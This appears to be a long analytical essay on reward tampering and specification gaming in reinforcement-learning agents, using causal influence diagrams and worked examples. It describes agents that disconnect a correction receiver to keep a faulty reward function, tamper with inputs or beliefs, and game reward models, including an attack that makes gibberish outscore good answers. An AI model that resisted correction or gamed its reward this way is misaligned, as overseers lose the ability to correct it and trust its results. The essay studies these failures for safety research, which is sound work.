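Current-function optimisation determines how the agent scores future outcomes, but not how the agent expects to act. If the reward function changes at the next step, the agent will use the new function to choose its later actions. It may push rocks into the goal area and then push them out again. Designers can make the agent plan for such a change, as the realistic agent in the 2016 models does, or ignore it, as the ignorant agent does.

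An agent that plans for the change starts with its last decision and calculates what it would do for every state and reward function it might have at that point. It repeats this for each earlier decision, back to the present. This creates the path A_1 → Θ^R_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3. The next reward function no longer scores S_3, but it still determines A_2, which affects S_3. The agent therefore has a reason to preserve its present function, and will guard it against its user as well as against accidents and hackers.

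An agent that ignores changes to its reward function chooses its action as if it would follow the current function for the rest of the episode. This belief is false whenever the function changes, so Everitt and colleagues draw one diagram for what will happen and another for what the agent believes. In the diagram of the agent's beliefs, no path leads from Θ^R_2 to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to change the function or to preserve it.

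Suppose a faulty reward function gives +1 for each rock in the goal area. One rock is already there, the agent can push in another on its next move, and ten states remain to be scored. Right after that move, the user will correct the weight to −1, unless the agent uses the move to disconnect the receiver. After the correction, the agent would push out one rock per move.

| Next move | Value if the agent plans for the correction | Value if the agent ignores it |
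|---|---|---|
| Push in the second rock | 3 | 20 |
| Disconnect the receiver | 19 | 19 |

Both agents score the future with the current, faulty reward function. The agent that plans for the correction expects a reward of 2 in the next state if it pushes in the second rock, then 1, then 0, because its corrected self will clear the rocks away. If it disconnects the receiver, it expects 1 in the next state and 2 in each of the remaining nine. The agent that ignores the correction expects 2 in all ten states if it pushes in the rock, so disconnecting the receiver would waste a move. It pushes in the rock, receives the correction and starts to remove both rocks.

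For an agent that plans ahead, current-function optimisation therefore replaces the incentive to rewrite a faulty function with an incentive to keep it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the 2016 theorems show that an agent can safely modify itself if and only if it scores the future with its current utility function. Such changes are safe only as judged by that function, which may be wrong. The same work concludes that an agent has an incentive to modify the people who enforce its goals if they obstruct it. This fits an agent that plans for corrections to its function, but an agent that ignores them has no such incentive to prevent its user from making them.

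Planning for changes to the reward function protects it only if the agent also scores the future with its current function. Everitt and Hutter point out that a standard agent's objective is the sum of the rewards it receives, whatever function produces them. Such an agent can therefore have an incentive to rewrite its reward function even if it foresees every consequence.

Ignoring the change creates other problems. The agent will walk across the parameter tiles if they lie on its shortest route, even though this may reverse its objective. It also has no reason to repair a broken channel for corrections. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that could start an unstoppable diamond-making process. It knows that its user wants only a million diamonds and will later change the reward function. It starts the process anyway because its current reward function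 rewards every diamond, and the user can't stop production by correcting the agent later.

Designers could discourage some of this through the reward function, for example with a penalty for stepping on the parameter tiles. Such a penalty depends on the agent's position, so a reward function that scores only states can include it. Whether designers can specify suitable penalties for more complex environments is an open question.

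If the agent learns its reward function from people, Everitt and colleagues clearly prefer an agent that ignores future changes to that function when it plans. They imagine an expert and a fool chasing the agent to give it feedback. An agent that plans for changes to its reward function runs from both at first. If the expert catches it, it then runs only from the fool, and if the fool catches it, only from the expert, because it protects whatever function it has at the time. To accept the user's changes while resisting all others, an agent would need some way to tell them apart.

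The kind of agent a designer gets can also depend on the learning algorithm, so a designer could get either kind without deliberately choosing it. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best actions afterwards, so it may ignore later changes to the objective. SARSA, a related algorithm, learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, so it may learn to plan for those changes.

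### Objections to belief-based reward

Belief-based reward works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs. These may be patterns of numbers in a neural network that nobody can interpret, and their format may change as the agent learns. A program that finds the diamonds in the agent's current representation may therefore misread a later one. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a reward model on the agent's internal states and updating it as they change. But this makes the remedy for false input depend on human feedback, which the agent may be able to corrupt.

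Hibbard's version requires the designer to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. For example, a utility function might return 1 when John Smith is healthy, and the agent must find a match in its model for John Smith and his health. If nothing matches, the agent may fail or keep searching. Hibbard expected designers to know enough about the physical world to write workable descriptions. His two examples do little to support this expectation, because he assumed that each description would match exactly one variable in a very small model.

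Even an accurate model includes beliefs that the reward function should not use. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its camera lens has beliefs about both the fake and the real diamonds, and it may not represent them separately. If the reward function uses the agent's belief about how many diamonds the camera will show, the agent again gains from adding fakes, even though all its beliefs are true.

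Another objection is that the agent might tamper with its beliefs, seeking something like Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would let people believe that their world was perfect. Everitt and colleagues reply that their agents choose actions by what they believe *now* about future states, not by what they will believe later. Suppose an agent can either work, with a 0.8 chance of finishing a task, or implant a false memory of having finished it. The agent predicts that implanting the memory would leave the task undone, so it values that option at 0. An agent that scored its future beliefs would value the false memory at 1 and prefer it to working.

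They support the reply with a diagram in which a node I_t represents the information the agent has at time t. The agent's first action can alter I_2, for instance by erasing an inconvenient fact. But the only path from I_2 to a later reward goes through the agent's next decision, A_2, so the agent gains only by making I_2 more informative. The diagram covers many types of belief tampering but not all, since an agent might also change how it draws conclusions from its information.

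The reply depends on how designers implement the reward. If a program reads the agent's beliefs at each step and sends back a number for the agent to maximise, the diagram has an arrow directly from I_2 to R_2, and false memories can increase the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues limit their claim to agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, and acknowledge that the question may be more subtle for model-free agents, which learn the value of actions directly from the rewards they receive.

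Even agents that plan with a learned model often settle on policies that work in the model but not in the world. The policy search exploits errors in the model, which resembles tampering with the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues answer that their claim concerns the whole system, in which the model is part of the agent. If the search alone is treated as the agent, the model becomes part of its environment, and the search may well have an incentive to exploit the model's errors. They expect this failure to be less dangerous than the others, because an agent that acts on false beliefs about the world is usually ineffective, whereas one that has changed its reward function may pursue the wrong goal competently.

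## Input tampering and gaming a badly specified reward

The case for belief-based reward assumes that the reward function received misleading input, but the function itself could also be at fault. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the program counts diamonds in an image without checking for fakes, and a better program would check. On this view, the agent has only gamed a badly written reward function.

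Everitt and colleagues classify input tampering both as reward tampering and as gaming. In 2019, they distinguished gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward process, from tampering, which modifies the process, and counted input tampering as tampering. Later in the same paper, they wrote that one can view input tampering as a special case of gaming. The 2021 version excludes gaming from reward tampering in its introduction, but then describes input tampering as a variety of gaming. Taken literally, these statements imply that input tampering can't occur, since any instance would have to be both gaming and not gaming.

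### Two meanings of gaming

The contradiction disappears if "gaming" has a broad and a narrow meaning. In the broad sense, an agent games a reward function whenever it earns reward that a better function would not have given. In the narrow sense, it must also leave every part of the reward process unchanged. An agent that earns reward from fake diamonds is gaming only in the broad sense.

One claim in the 2021 paper supports the broad sense. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then there is a history-based reward function that avoids the input tampering problem. One such function gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, it would require the agent to step up, step right and then stop. A better reward function could therefore have prevented the tampering in principle, but a designer who knew the right policy could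 program the agent to follow it and would not need a reward function.

DeepMind's 2020 blog post *Specification gaming* uses a still broader definition, covering any behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a comment on the post, one of its authors says this can happen in design, when the specification fails to capture the human concept of the task, or in implementation, when the designers make incorrect assumptions about the environment or fail to prevent tampering.

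Even in the broad sense, not all input tampering is gaming, since a robot that smears mud on its lens may gain nothing. The narrow sense is more useful for classifying failures because it makes gaming and tampering mutually exclusive.

### What the agent altered

To apply the narrow sense, one can ask whether the agent altered the relation between the task-relevant facts and the reward function's input, or only visited states that the function overrates. Let K be the set of observation functions within the designer's intended range. An agent that overrated states reward too highly, with its reward process intact, satisfies

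Θ^O_t ∈ K and R_t > R^∗_t.

An agent that tampers with its input moves Θ^O_t outside K.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, including a clear case of gaming. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

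Driving in circles broke the correlation between a high score and progress towards the finish, but that correlation held only among the states that players usually reach. The game counted targets in the lagoon exactly as it did on the rest of the course. The rough test in the 2021 paper concerns how a change in a task-relevant fact would affect the input. Driving in circles altered none of those effects, so it was not input tampering under this test.

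Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had no lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. They sort failures by whether the reward or the environment was flawed, but acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy because the two together specify the task. Sorting failures by what the agent altered avoids having to decide whether the reward or the environment was at fault.

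A less clear case is the cleaning robot that stares at a clean patch of floor to avoid seeing dirt. Everitt and Hutter classified this as a misleading observation rather than a corrupted one, because the robot does not modify its sensors. If the designer lets the robot look in any direction, the robot is gaming a reward function that treats unseen dirt as absent. If the designer had required the sensors to sweep the whole room every few minutes, staring at one patch would be input tampering.

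The robot hand that only seemed to hold an object is closer to tampering. People judged the grasp from a single viewpoint, and when the hand was between the camera and the object, they saw much the same image whether or not the hand had gripped anything. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which changed what people could see but not their idea of a successful grasp. DeepMind instead treats the case as specification gaming through inaccurate human feedback, which more feedback could correct. Both descriptions can be right, because the false view reached the reward model through people's judgments.

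The sources disagree on how to classify the coloured tape. Tape on a Stop sign can make an image classifier label it as a speed limit of 45, although people still see a Stop sign with a little graffiti. Everitt and colleagues imagined a factory robot that puts up tape so that its neural-network reward function registers all the boxes as moved. They listed this as input tampering in 2019, and the 2018 report had listed it as corruption of the observation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for learning reward functions from people, classifies such adversarial inputs as gaming because they exploit a weakness in the reward model.

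Gaming seems the better label if the boxes remain visible. Moving one would still change the image, and a person looking at the same image could tell that the work was unfinished. The reward function still receives this information despite the tape, but scores it incorrectly. The 2021 version no longer includes the tape among its examples of input tampering.

In the GPS example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. Everitt and Hutter attributed this to a faulty observation function in 2018, while the 2019 and 2021 papers list it as input tampering. The right classification depends on details the example leaves out. Suppose the receiver has always reported the destination's coordinates when the car is in a certain tunnel. A car that parks there has altered nothing, and its reading would be correct again once it drove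 out. This is closer to gaming, though the flaw is in the sensor instead of the reward function. Suppose instead that the car restarts the receiver several times, which makes it freeze on the destination's coordinates. The car's position then stops affecting the reading, so the car has tampered with the input.

### Altered inputs in video games

The tape and GPS examples are hypothetical, but agents have altered their reward function's input in video games. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to find the Oracle, a character who is somewhere on levels four to nine. *Motif* (2023) describes an agent that learned from both the task's reward and a second reward based on a language model's judgments. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate without leaving the first level.

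The agent killed a yellow mold and ate its corpse, which caused hallucinations that made monsters look like other characters. The agent then had to avoid attacking a nearby monster and survive until the monster looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success used only the character's appearance, so it marked the task complete.

The Oracle's symbol normally appears only where the Oracle is, but during a hallucination it can appear anywhere. The agent had therefore altered the relation between the task and the input, using moves that the game allows. An agent trained only on the task's own reward did not find this trick. The researchers speculated that the second reward had led their agent to explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. A reward function may therefore seem reliable until a more capable agent is trained on it.

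Dharna and colleagues also describe a Minecraft agent that found a way to display items it hadn't made. It clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed its inventory before the crafting grid had filled. The item then appeared in the inventory and earned reward, but the agent couldn't use it. The glitch had always been in the game, like the fault in the tunnel version of the GPS case, but here the agent's own clicks produced the false display.

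### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In all these cases, something separates the facts from the reward function, such as a camera, a GPS receiver or a game display. When a reward model scores a language model's answer, the answer is itself the input, so there is no sensor to falsify. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, studied whether meaningless text could still earn a high reward. They trained an attacking language model in four steps:

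1. The attacking model writes an answer to a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered words or parts of words.
2. A fixed mapping turns these tokens into different ones, so that the answer becomes gibberish.
3. The reward model scores the gibberish as an answer to the prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning uses the score to update the attacking model.

One mapping kept the token numbers but read them with another model's vocabulary, and the other shuffled the vocabulary at random. The researchers trained on 10,000 prompts, then tested eight responses to each of 100 prompts and compared their scores with those of answers by OpenAI's GPT-5. They attacked two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

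| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack with another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacking model's response was a mix of repeated programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. The Llama-based model scored this response 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

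Random tokens scored badly on the reward models. Before training, responses with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model. The high scores therefore came from the search for particular patterns, not from a general tendency to overrate strange text. Scores also depended on length. In the attack with another model's vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of the responses averaged only about 7, but the full 2,048 averaged more than 30, so a check that scored only the opening of each response would have missed the problem.

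This is gaming, because the reward model received the complete text and a human reading the same text would see that it does not answer the prompt. The mapping resembles an altered observation function, but the researchers set it before training and the attacking model could not change it.

In the definition of input tampering, the intended range applies to the relation between facts and input, not to the input itself. Gibberish is therefore not tampering just because designers expected answers in ordinary language. An input can be unfamiliar and still accurate. If every unfamiliar input counted as tampering, so would an excellent answer unlike anything in the training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* mentions a similar difficulty in separating loopholes from creative solutions, such as a famous unconventional move by the Go program AlphaGo.

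The experiment proves that high-scoring gibberish exists and that an attacker can find it from scores alone. It does not show that ordinary training would produce it, because the mapping made gibberish much easier to reach and the researchers switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. However, Dharna and colleagues report a related failure without that mapping. Rainbow Teaming, a system that searches for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, used a reward model to judge the responses. Its archive filled with strange prompts that led the reward model to classify safe responses as unsafe. A judge that compared responses instead of scoring them was harder to fool.

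An output can also contain false claims about itself. In ACES, a system for generating programming puzzles, one language model writes each puzzle and another labels the skills it requires. The first model added comments that falsely described simple puzzles as requiring advanced skills, and the second repeated these claims in its labels. The second model could see the code, so this was gaming too. The researchers nevertheless fixed it by changing the input, removing the comments so that the second model saw only the code.

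### Missing information and wrong values

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that preventing gaming requires a more accurate reward model, whereas preventing tampering may require more secure software, hardware and feedback. Everitt and colleagues warned in 2019 that belief-based reward addresses input tampering but not other forms of gaming. Their example is an elevator. If the designers penalise total waiting time, the elevator does best by picking people up quickly and never letting them out. If they also penalise travel time, it serves the lower floors well but neglects the higher ones when busy. Penalising the squares of these times produces sensible behaviour. The elevator could have perfect information about every passenger in all three cases, so more accurate beliefs would not help.

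But belief-based reward can also prevent some gaming. The cleaning robot would gain nothing by looking away if its reward depended on how much dirt it believed was in the room. This remedy can help when the reward function lacked information, but not when it valued the wrong thing. That distinction does not always match the one between gaming and tampering.

| Case | Did the agent alter the relation between facts and input? | Would it still gain if the function scored its accurate beliefs about the task? |
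|---|---|---|
| Boat circling for points | No | Yes, if the function still valued targets |
| Robot looking away from dirt | Not if the designer permits every direction | No |
| Hand that seems to hold an object | Yes, by hiding the grip | No |
| Tape that fools a classifier | No, if the boxes remain visible | No, if the function reads the beliefs correctly |
| Car with a GPS bug | Only if it causes the fault | No |
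| Hallucinated Oracle | Yes | No |
| Gibberish answer | No | Yes, if the same reward model scored the text |

The remedy still requires evidence from which the agent can form accurate beliefs. The car, for example, needs a map or a camera to know that its GPS reading is wrong. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent can game a belief-based reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. A neural network that misreads images with tape in them might misread some patterns of belief too. Accurate beliefs don't help with the gibberish, because the reward model already has the whole text. Zhang and colleagues suggest training reward models on the examples that fooled them, which is a remedy for gaming.

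Human feedback can help with both failures. A user who sees the boat circling can correct the reward function. Everitt and Hutter argue that feedback also gives the agent less reason to falsify its observations, because the reward predictor can learn to give less reward for a situation that only looks good. The agent must then do something useful or find a new deception. How well this works depends on how quickly the predictor adapts, how easily the agent finds new deceptions, and whether the agent tampers with the feedback.

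## Cases that depend on where the boundary is drawn

Putting a fake diamond on the camera lens counts as input tampering because the modeller chose to give the camera image and the reward function separate nodes. Another modeller could divide the same machine differently, and the same behaviour by the robot could then count as reward function tampering.

### One camera, three drawings

Take a camera that films the goal area and a program that scores the image with one weight for diamonds and one for rocks. In the reward chain, R_t = R(O(S_t; Θ^O_t); Θ^R_t), the function is the program with its current weights and the input is the image. A modeller could instead define a function with two arguments,

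U(o, θ) = R(o; θ),

which takes an image and a set of weights and returns a score. U never changes. The weights are now data that U reads along with the image, so the input is the pair (O_t, Θ^R_t). An agent that flips the weight on rocks has left the function alone and falsified part of its input.

A modeller could also treat the camera and the program as a single function,

F(s; Φ_t) = R(O(s; Θ^O_t); Θ^R_t), with Φ_t = (Θ^O_t, Θ^R_t).

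The input is now the state of the goal area itself. Covering the lens changes Φ_t, so it is reward function tampering. The image can stay in the diagram as information for the agent.

| Drawing | Reward function | Input | Flipping a weight | Covering the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate nodes | Program with its weights | Image | Function tampering | Input tampering |
| Fixed program | Program without its weights | Image and weights | Input tampering | Input tampering |
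| Whole chain | Camera, program and weights | State of the goal area | Function tampering | Function tampering |

These labels apply only if the designer restates the conditions for each way of drawing the boundary. For example, if the reward function is defined as a fixed program, the weights are part of its input, so the permitted inputs must include only those where the weights stay as the user set them.

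With two rocks in the goal area, covering the lens gives a reward of 0 and flipping the weight on rocks gives a reward of 2 in all three diagrams. Each policy produces the same probabilities for states, images, weights and rewards in every diagram, so its expected total reward is also the same. The best policy for an agent that maximises reward is therefore the same too, and we can't tell which diagram is right by watching such an agent.

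Everitt and colleagues let the modeler choose where to draw the boundary in their own models. In 2019, they described their model of a changeable observation function as an ordinary POMDP in which one *interprets* part of the state as the observation function.

How the diagram is drawn affects which kind of tampering has occurred, but not whether the behaviour is a failure. That depends on what the designers want, as with the two designers of the same board. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, gives the example of an AI that tricks a human tester into pressing its reward button, which is a success if the developers only want to get rid of a meddlesome inspector.

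### Grounds for choosing a drawing

Everitt and colleagues argue that the key difference between the two kinds of tampering is what one can query. Anyone with a copy of the reward function can run it on any string of bits, but nobody can simply load a state of the world into the observation function. This is a good reason to reject the whole-chain drawing, but not the fixed-program drawing, since U accepts any image with any weights. What one can query also varies between systems. In a gridworld, a short program draws the agent's view, so designers can query the "camera" as easily as the scorer. If a person gives the rewards, designers can't fully query either the person's eyes or their judgment.

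The boundary could also be drawn according to what the designers control. They write the reward program but can't change how light and lenses behave. This favours separate nodes, because the fixed-program drawing combines weights that the designers set with an image that they don't. However, designers also choose, mount and calibrate the camera, and they may be unable to retrain a reward model that comes from another company. Tampering can also transfer control to the agent, so this criterion has to refer to who was *meant* to control each part.

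Both function tampering and input tampering can last, so persistence does not distinguish them. A rewritten reward function keeps returning false rewards until someone restores it. A single false image affects only one reward, but a fake diamond taped to the lens affects every reward until it is removed. Tampering lasts when it changes a rule that produces values rather than one of those values, and the observation and the reward each have both a rule and a value.

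| | Value at one step | Lasting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Insert one false image | Tape a fake diamond to the lens |
| Reward | Overwrite one reward | Flip a weight |

For a designer, the most useful way to draw the boundary may be by which repair works. In the one-step example, an agent can work, rewrite the reward function or cover the sensor. A standard agent values working at 0.8 and each of the other options at 1, wherever the boundary is drawn. Under current-function optimisation, the values depend on the boundary, because the agent holds fixed whatever the modeller has labelled the reward function.

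| Drawing | What stays fixed when the agent scores the future | Work | Rewrite | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Nothing that could have changed | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate nodes | The weights | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole chain | The weights and the camera | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed program, the agent scores a future image using the weights in place at that time, as a standard agent does, so the repair has no effect. The whole-chain diagram would be the safest, but designers can seldom supply a copy of the observation function. Using separate nodes protects as much of the chain as they can copy.

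This argument is partly circular, because the repair protects whatever the designers count as the reward function but doesn't help them decide what to count. It does show that a causal influence diagram is a poor guide to design if it labels as input something the designers could have kept fixed.

Some people doubt that the repairs differ. The online post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes input tampering, function tampering and direct tampering with the reward signal. One commenter would group all three together, because an agent that predicts the results of its plans and evaluates those results with its current values would reject all three. Another replies that the agent's current values might favour tampering.

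However, the commenter's single repair combines current-function optimisation with belief-based reward, and an agent with only one of them still tampers in the way the other would prevent. So the combined repair is not evidence that there is only one failure.

### Code before and after the scorer

Some code usually crops, resizes or brightens the camera's image before it reaches the scorer. Suppose the goal area holds two rocks, and the agent changes the crop so that both fall outside the picture. The observed reward rises from −2 to 0. By the criteria of query and control, the cropping code belongs to the reward function, because the designers wrote it and can run it on any image, even though its position between the facts and the scorer's input suggests input tampering.

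Under current-function optimisation, the result depends on how much code the designers include in the fixed copy. If the copy contains only the scorer, the agent predicts that changing the crop will produce an image without rocks, which it scores 0. If the copy also contains the original cropping code, the agent predicts the full image and scores it −2, so it gains nothing by changing the crop. Designers therefore have a reason to count preprocessing as part of the function, as long as the agent can predict the raw data.

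After the reward program computes a score, it stores the number in a memory cell, and a channel carries it to the learning algorithm. An agent that overwrites the number in either place changes neither the program nor its input. Researchers have classified this reward-signal corruption in several ways.

Everitt and colleagues count tampering with the program's output as function tampering, as when their hypothetical system administrator overwrites a variable in memory. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* instead reserves "wireheading" for corruption of the signal, such as setting the reward register.

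*AIXIjs* (2017), a simulation platform, includes a gridworld with a tile that lets the agent set every later reward to about 10^16. The accompanying paper describes this as the agent modifying its own *sensors*, which sounds like input tampering. The platform approximates AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, which receives each reward together with an observation as a single percept, so a false reward is false sensory data.

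Current-function optimisation supports classifying the overwriting of the stored number as function tampering, because an agent that computes its own scores has no reason to alter that number. But an auditor who reruns the reward function and compares the result with the stored number will detect an overwritten number and miss a rewritten function, since in the second case the two numbers will agree.

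### Six places to interfere

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) draw causal influence diagrams for an AIXI-like agent that can affect parts of its own machinery. They distinguish six targets besides the state of the world, which avoids forcing the signal into either category.

| Target | What the agent does | Closest label with separate nodes | Tested? |
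|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Replaces the number it receives | Neither, unless the function includes its output | Yes |
| Reward function | Makes every state yield the maximum | Function tampering | Yes |
| Observation | Replaces the data it receives | Input tampering | Yes |
| Observation function | Makes every state look rewarding | Input tampering | Yes |
| Belief | Edits its stored belief | Input tampering, if the function scores beliefs | No |
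| Belief update | Makes all evidence support the most rewarding belief | Input tampering, if the function scores beliefs | No |

In a diagram where the reward comes directly from the state, Majha and colleagues find that the agent has no incentive to change the observation or the observation function, because neither lies on a path to the reward.

Majha and colleagues tested the first four targets in AIXIjs, on boards between 7 and 20 squares wide. The agent could earn reward from dispensers or walk to a blue tile that altered one of the four targets. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. The paper includes screenshots of the runs but no success rates. Whichever target the tile altered, the agent tampered by visiting it, so an observer would have to know how the tile worked to say which kind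 of tampering had occurred.

The entries for beliefs are more doubtful. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning agent that receives more reward when it believes a room is tidy, and that edits the memory address where this belief is stored. An agent would have a reason to do this, or to implant a false memory of finished work, only if it scores its *later* beliefs.

Majha and colleagues' formal definition also depends on where the boundary is drawn. They call an agent dualistic if its actions affect only the state node, and they hold that such an agent does not wirehead. But if a modeller puts the reward signal, the functions and the beliefs into the state node, every agent becomes dualistic and none counts as wireheading. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between state and observation is a difficult modelling choice.

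Unlike the 2021 definition of input tampering, theirs has no permitted range. They concede that it may count some desirable changes as wireheading, such as an agent improving its observation function to collect better data.

### Whether a world model belongs to the agent

The boundary around the agent can be as hard to draw as the one around the reward function. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a real-world agent as a physical system whose parts can work against each other. A planner and its learned world model are one example.

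Suppose a robot's model wrongly predicts that a diamond pushed against a certain wall will pass through it into the goal area 90% of the time. The model correctly predicts that pushing the diamond around the wall succeeds 70% of the time. The robot therefore plans to push the diamond against the wall, and the diamond never reaches the goal area.

If the agent is the whole robot, it has made a mistake, but if the agent is only the search, the model is part of its environment. Everitt and colleagues allow that the search may then have an incentive to exploit the model.

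Even then, this seems closer to gaming than to input tampering. The search has found a place where the model was already wrong, much as the boat found a lagoon where the score was a poor guide to the race, but it has not changed how the model relates facts to predictions. The case would change if the robot also chose its own training data and avoided the wall so that retraining never corrected the error. The robot would then be influencing the model by preventing a correction, which could be input tampering if the designers had assumed that the model would keep learning.

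An example from the 2021 paper shows that a change to the model can resemble a change to the reward function. A model that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 may represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterward. If a belief-based reward function multiplies the two numbers by weights of 1 and 0, the reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither the agent's belief nor the world has changed. Swapping the weights instead would have had the same effect.

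An agent that plans for future changes to its model has a reason to preserve the old model, or to edit the reward function so that it keeps rewarding the same thing under the new one. Whether such an edit counts as tampering depends on whether the designers allowed the agent to make it. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent that ignores future changes to its model has no incentive to influence them, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

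### Functions as mechanism nodes

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for what counts as an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The robot's search passes this test because it chooses another plan when the model changes. The system made up of the search, the model and the training process also passes, because it adapts when the real world changes. Since both pass, the test doesn't determine which boundary to use.

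Choosing the wrong boundary can conceal an incentive. If a modeller treats the critic in an actor-critic system as the only agent, the diagram shows no incentive to control the state or the reward, although in practice the system tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies the actor and the critic as separate agents, and a less detailed diagram that treats them as one agent shows the expected incentive.

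Kenton and colleagues also use a notation that seems well suited to separating functions from inputs. Each ordinary variable, which they call object-level, has a *mechanism* variable that determines how it depends on its object-level parents. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. Going right finds the cheese with probability

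0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left with probability 0.3. The mouse's position is an object-level variable, and the slip rate is part of its mechanism. The probability of cheese on each side belongs to the mechanism of the mouse's utility. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left.

The notation separates rules from values, as persistence did. In the reward chain, the image and the reward are object-level variables, while the observation function Θ^O and the weights Θ^R are their mechanisms. Reward input tampering can change Θ^O and reward function tampering can change Θ^R, so both can change a rule. The difference in node type between the weights and the image is therefore not enough to rule out the fixed-program drawing, which puts them together.

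Tampering is also hard to represent in this notation, because a mechanism node can receive arrows from other mechanisms but not from object-level variables. If an agent can rewrite its reward program during an episode, the diagram needs an arrow from the action A_1 to Θ^R_2. The modeller therefore has to draw Θ^R_2 as an ordinary object-level variable with its own mechanism, the update distribution. Everitt and colleagues in effect do this when they give Θ^R_2 a round node.

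Kenton and colleagues explain the difference between mechanism variables and object-level variables by imagining many episodes. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every episode, so the mouse can adapt to it. An intervention on an object-level variable applies in just one episode, after the mouse has finished learning. Whether rewriting the reward function changes a mechanism may therefore depend on where the modeller ends one episode and starts the next.

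*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. Kenton and colleagues also note that whether a node is a decision, utility or chance node depends on which variables the model includes. If a modeller leaves out a utility node, the algorithm labels its parents as utilities. Without the reward node, the image and the weights could both become utilities, and the diagram would no longer contain a reward function or its input.

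Mechanism nodes are more useful for finding hidden dependencies. Suppose a reward model learns from images taken by the same camera that later supplies its input. A lasting change to the camera would also change the trained reward model, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of the image to the mechanism of the reward. An ordinary diagram with separate nodes for Θ^O and Θ^R might omit this arrow. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the usual graphical analysis of incentives is reliable only when no arrows point into the mechanisms of non-decision nodes.

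### Which part of the chain the agent takes for its reward

An agent that learns about its reward from experience has a problem similar to that of a modeller who knows how the machine works. Cohen and colleagues argue that such an agent can never tell the reward message from what the message refers to. If people send a high reward when something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them.

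The argument can be set out as five premises:

1. The agent learns what its goal is from its observations, which include rewards.
2. It considers several hypotheses about what the reward depends on, including the equipment that delivers it.
3. It has no strong prior belief in the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. It plans well enough to see the value of an experiment, and the experiment costs little.
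5. It can find a way to interfere with the equipment.

In the gridworld, the reward might follow the real diamonds, the camera image, the program's output or the number in memory. All four hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nobody interferes with the chain, so by Bayes' rule, more experience without interference doesn't change the relative probabilities the agent assigns to them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives similar examples, in which an agent thinks its reward is whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard, or depends on the pixels a certain camera records.

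An experiment can separate some of these hypotheses, as with the piece of paper in front of the magic box. To see when one is worthwhile, suppose the agent has n steps left and honest work earns r per step, with r between 0 and 1. The agent assigns probability p to the hypothesis that reward follows the image, and otherwise expects someone to inspect the goal area in person. A picture in front of the camera earns 1 if the image determines the reward and 0 if it doesn't. If the picture fails, the agent returns to work. Trying it is worth

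p·n + (1 − p)·r·(n − 1),

while honest work throughout is worth r·n. The agent tries the picture if

n > (1 − p)·r / (p·(1 − r)).

With r = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the experiment is worthwhile if more than 4 steps remain. With p = 0.01, more than 99 steps must remain. A strong prior belief in the intended hypothesis can therefore delay the experiment without preventing it, unless the agent rules out the other hypothesis completely or a failed experiment has lasting negative effects. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may never try it.

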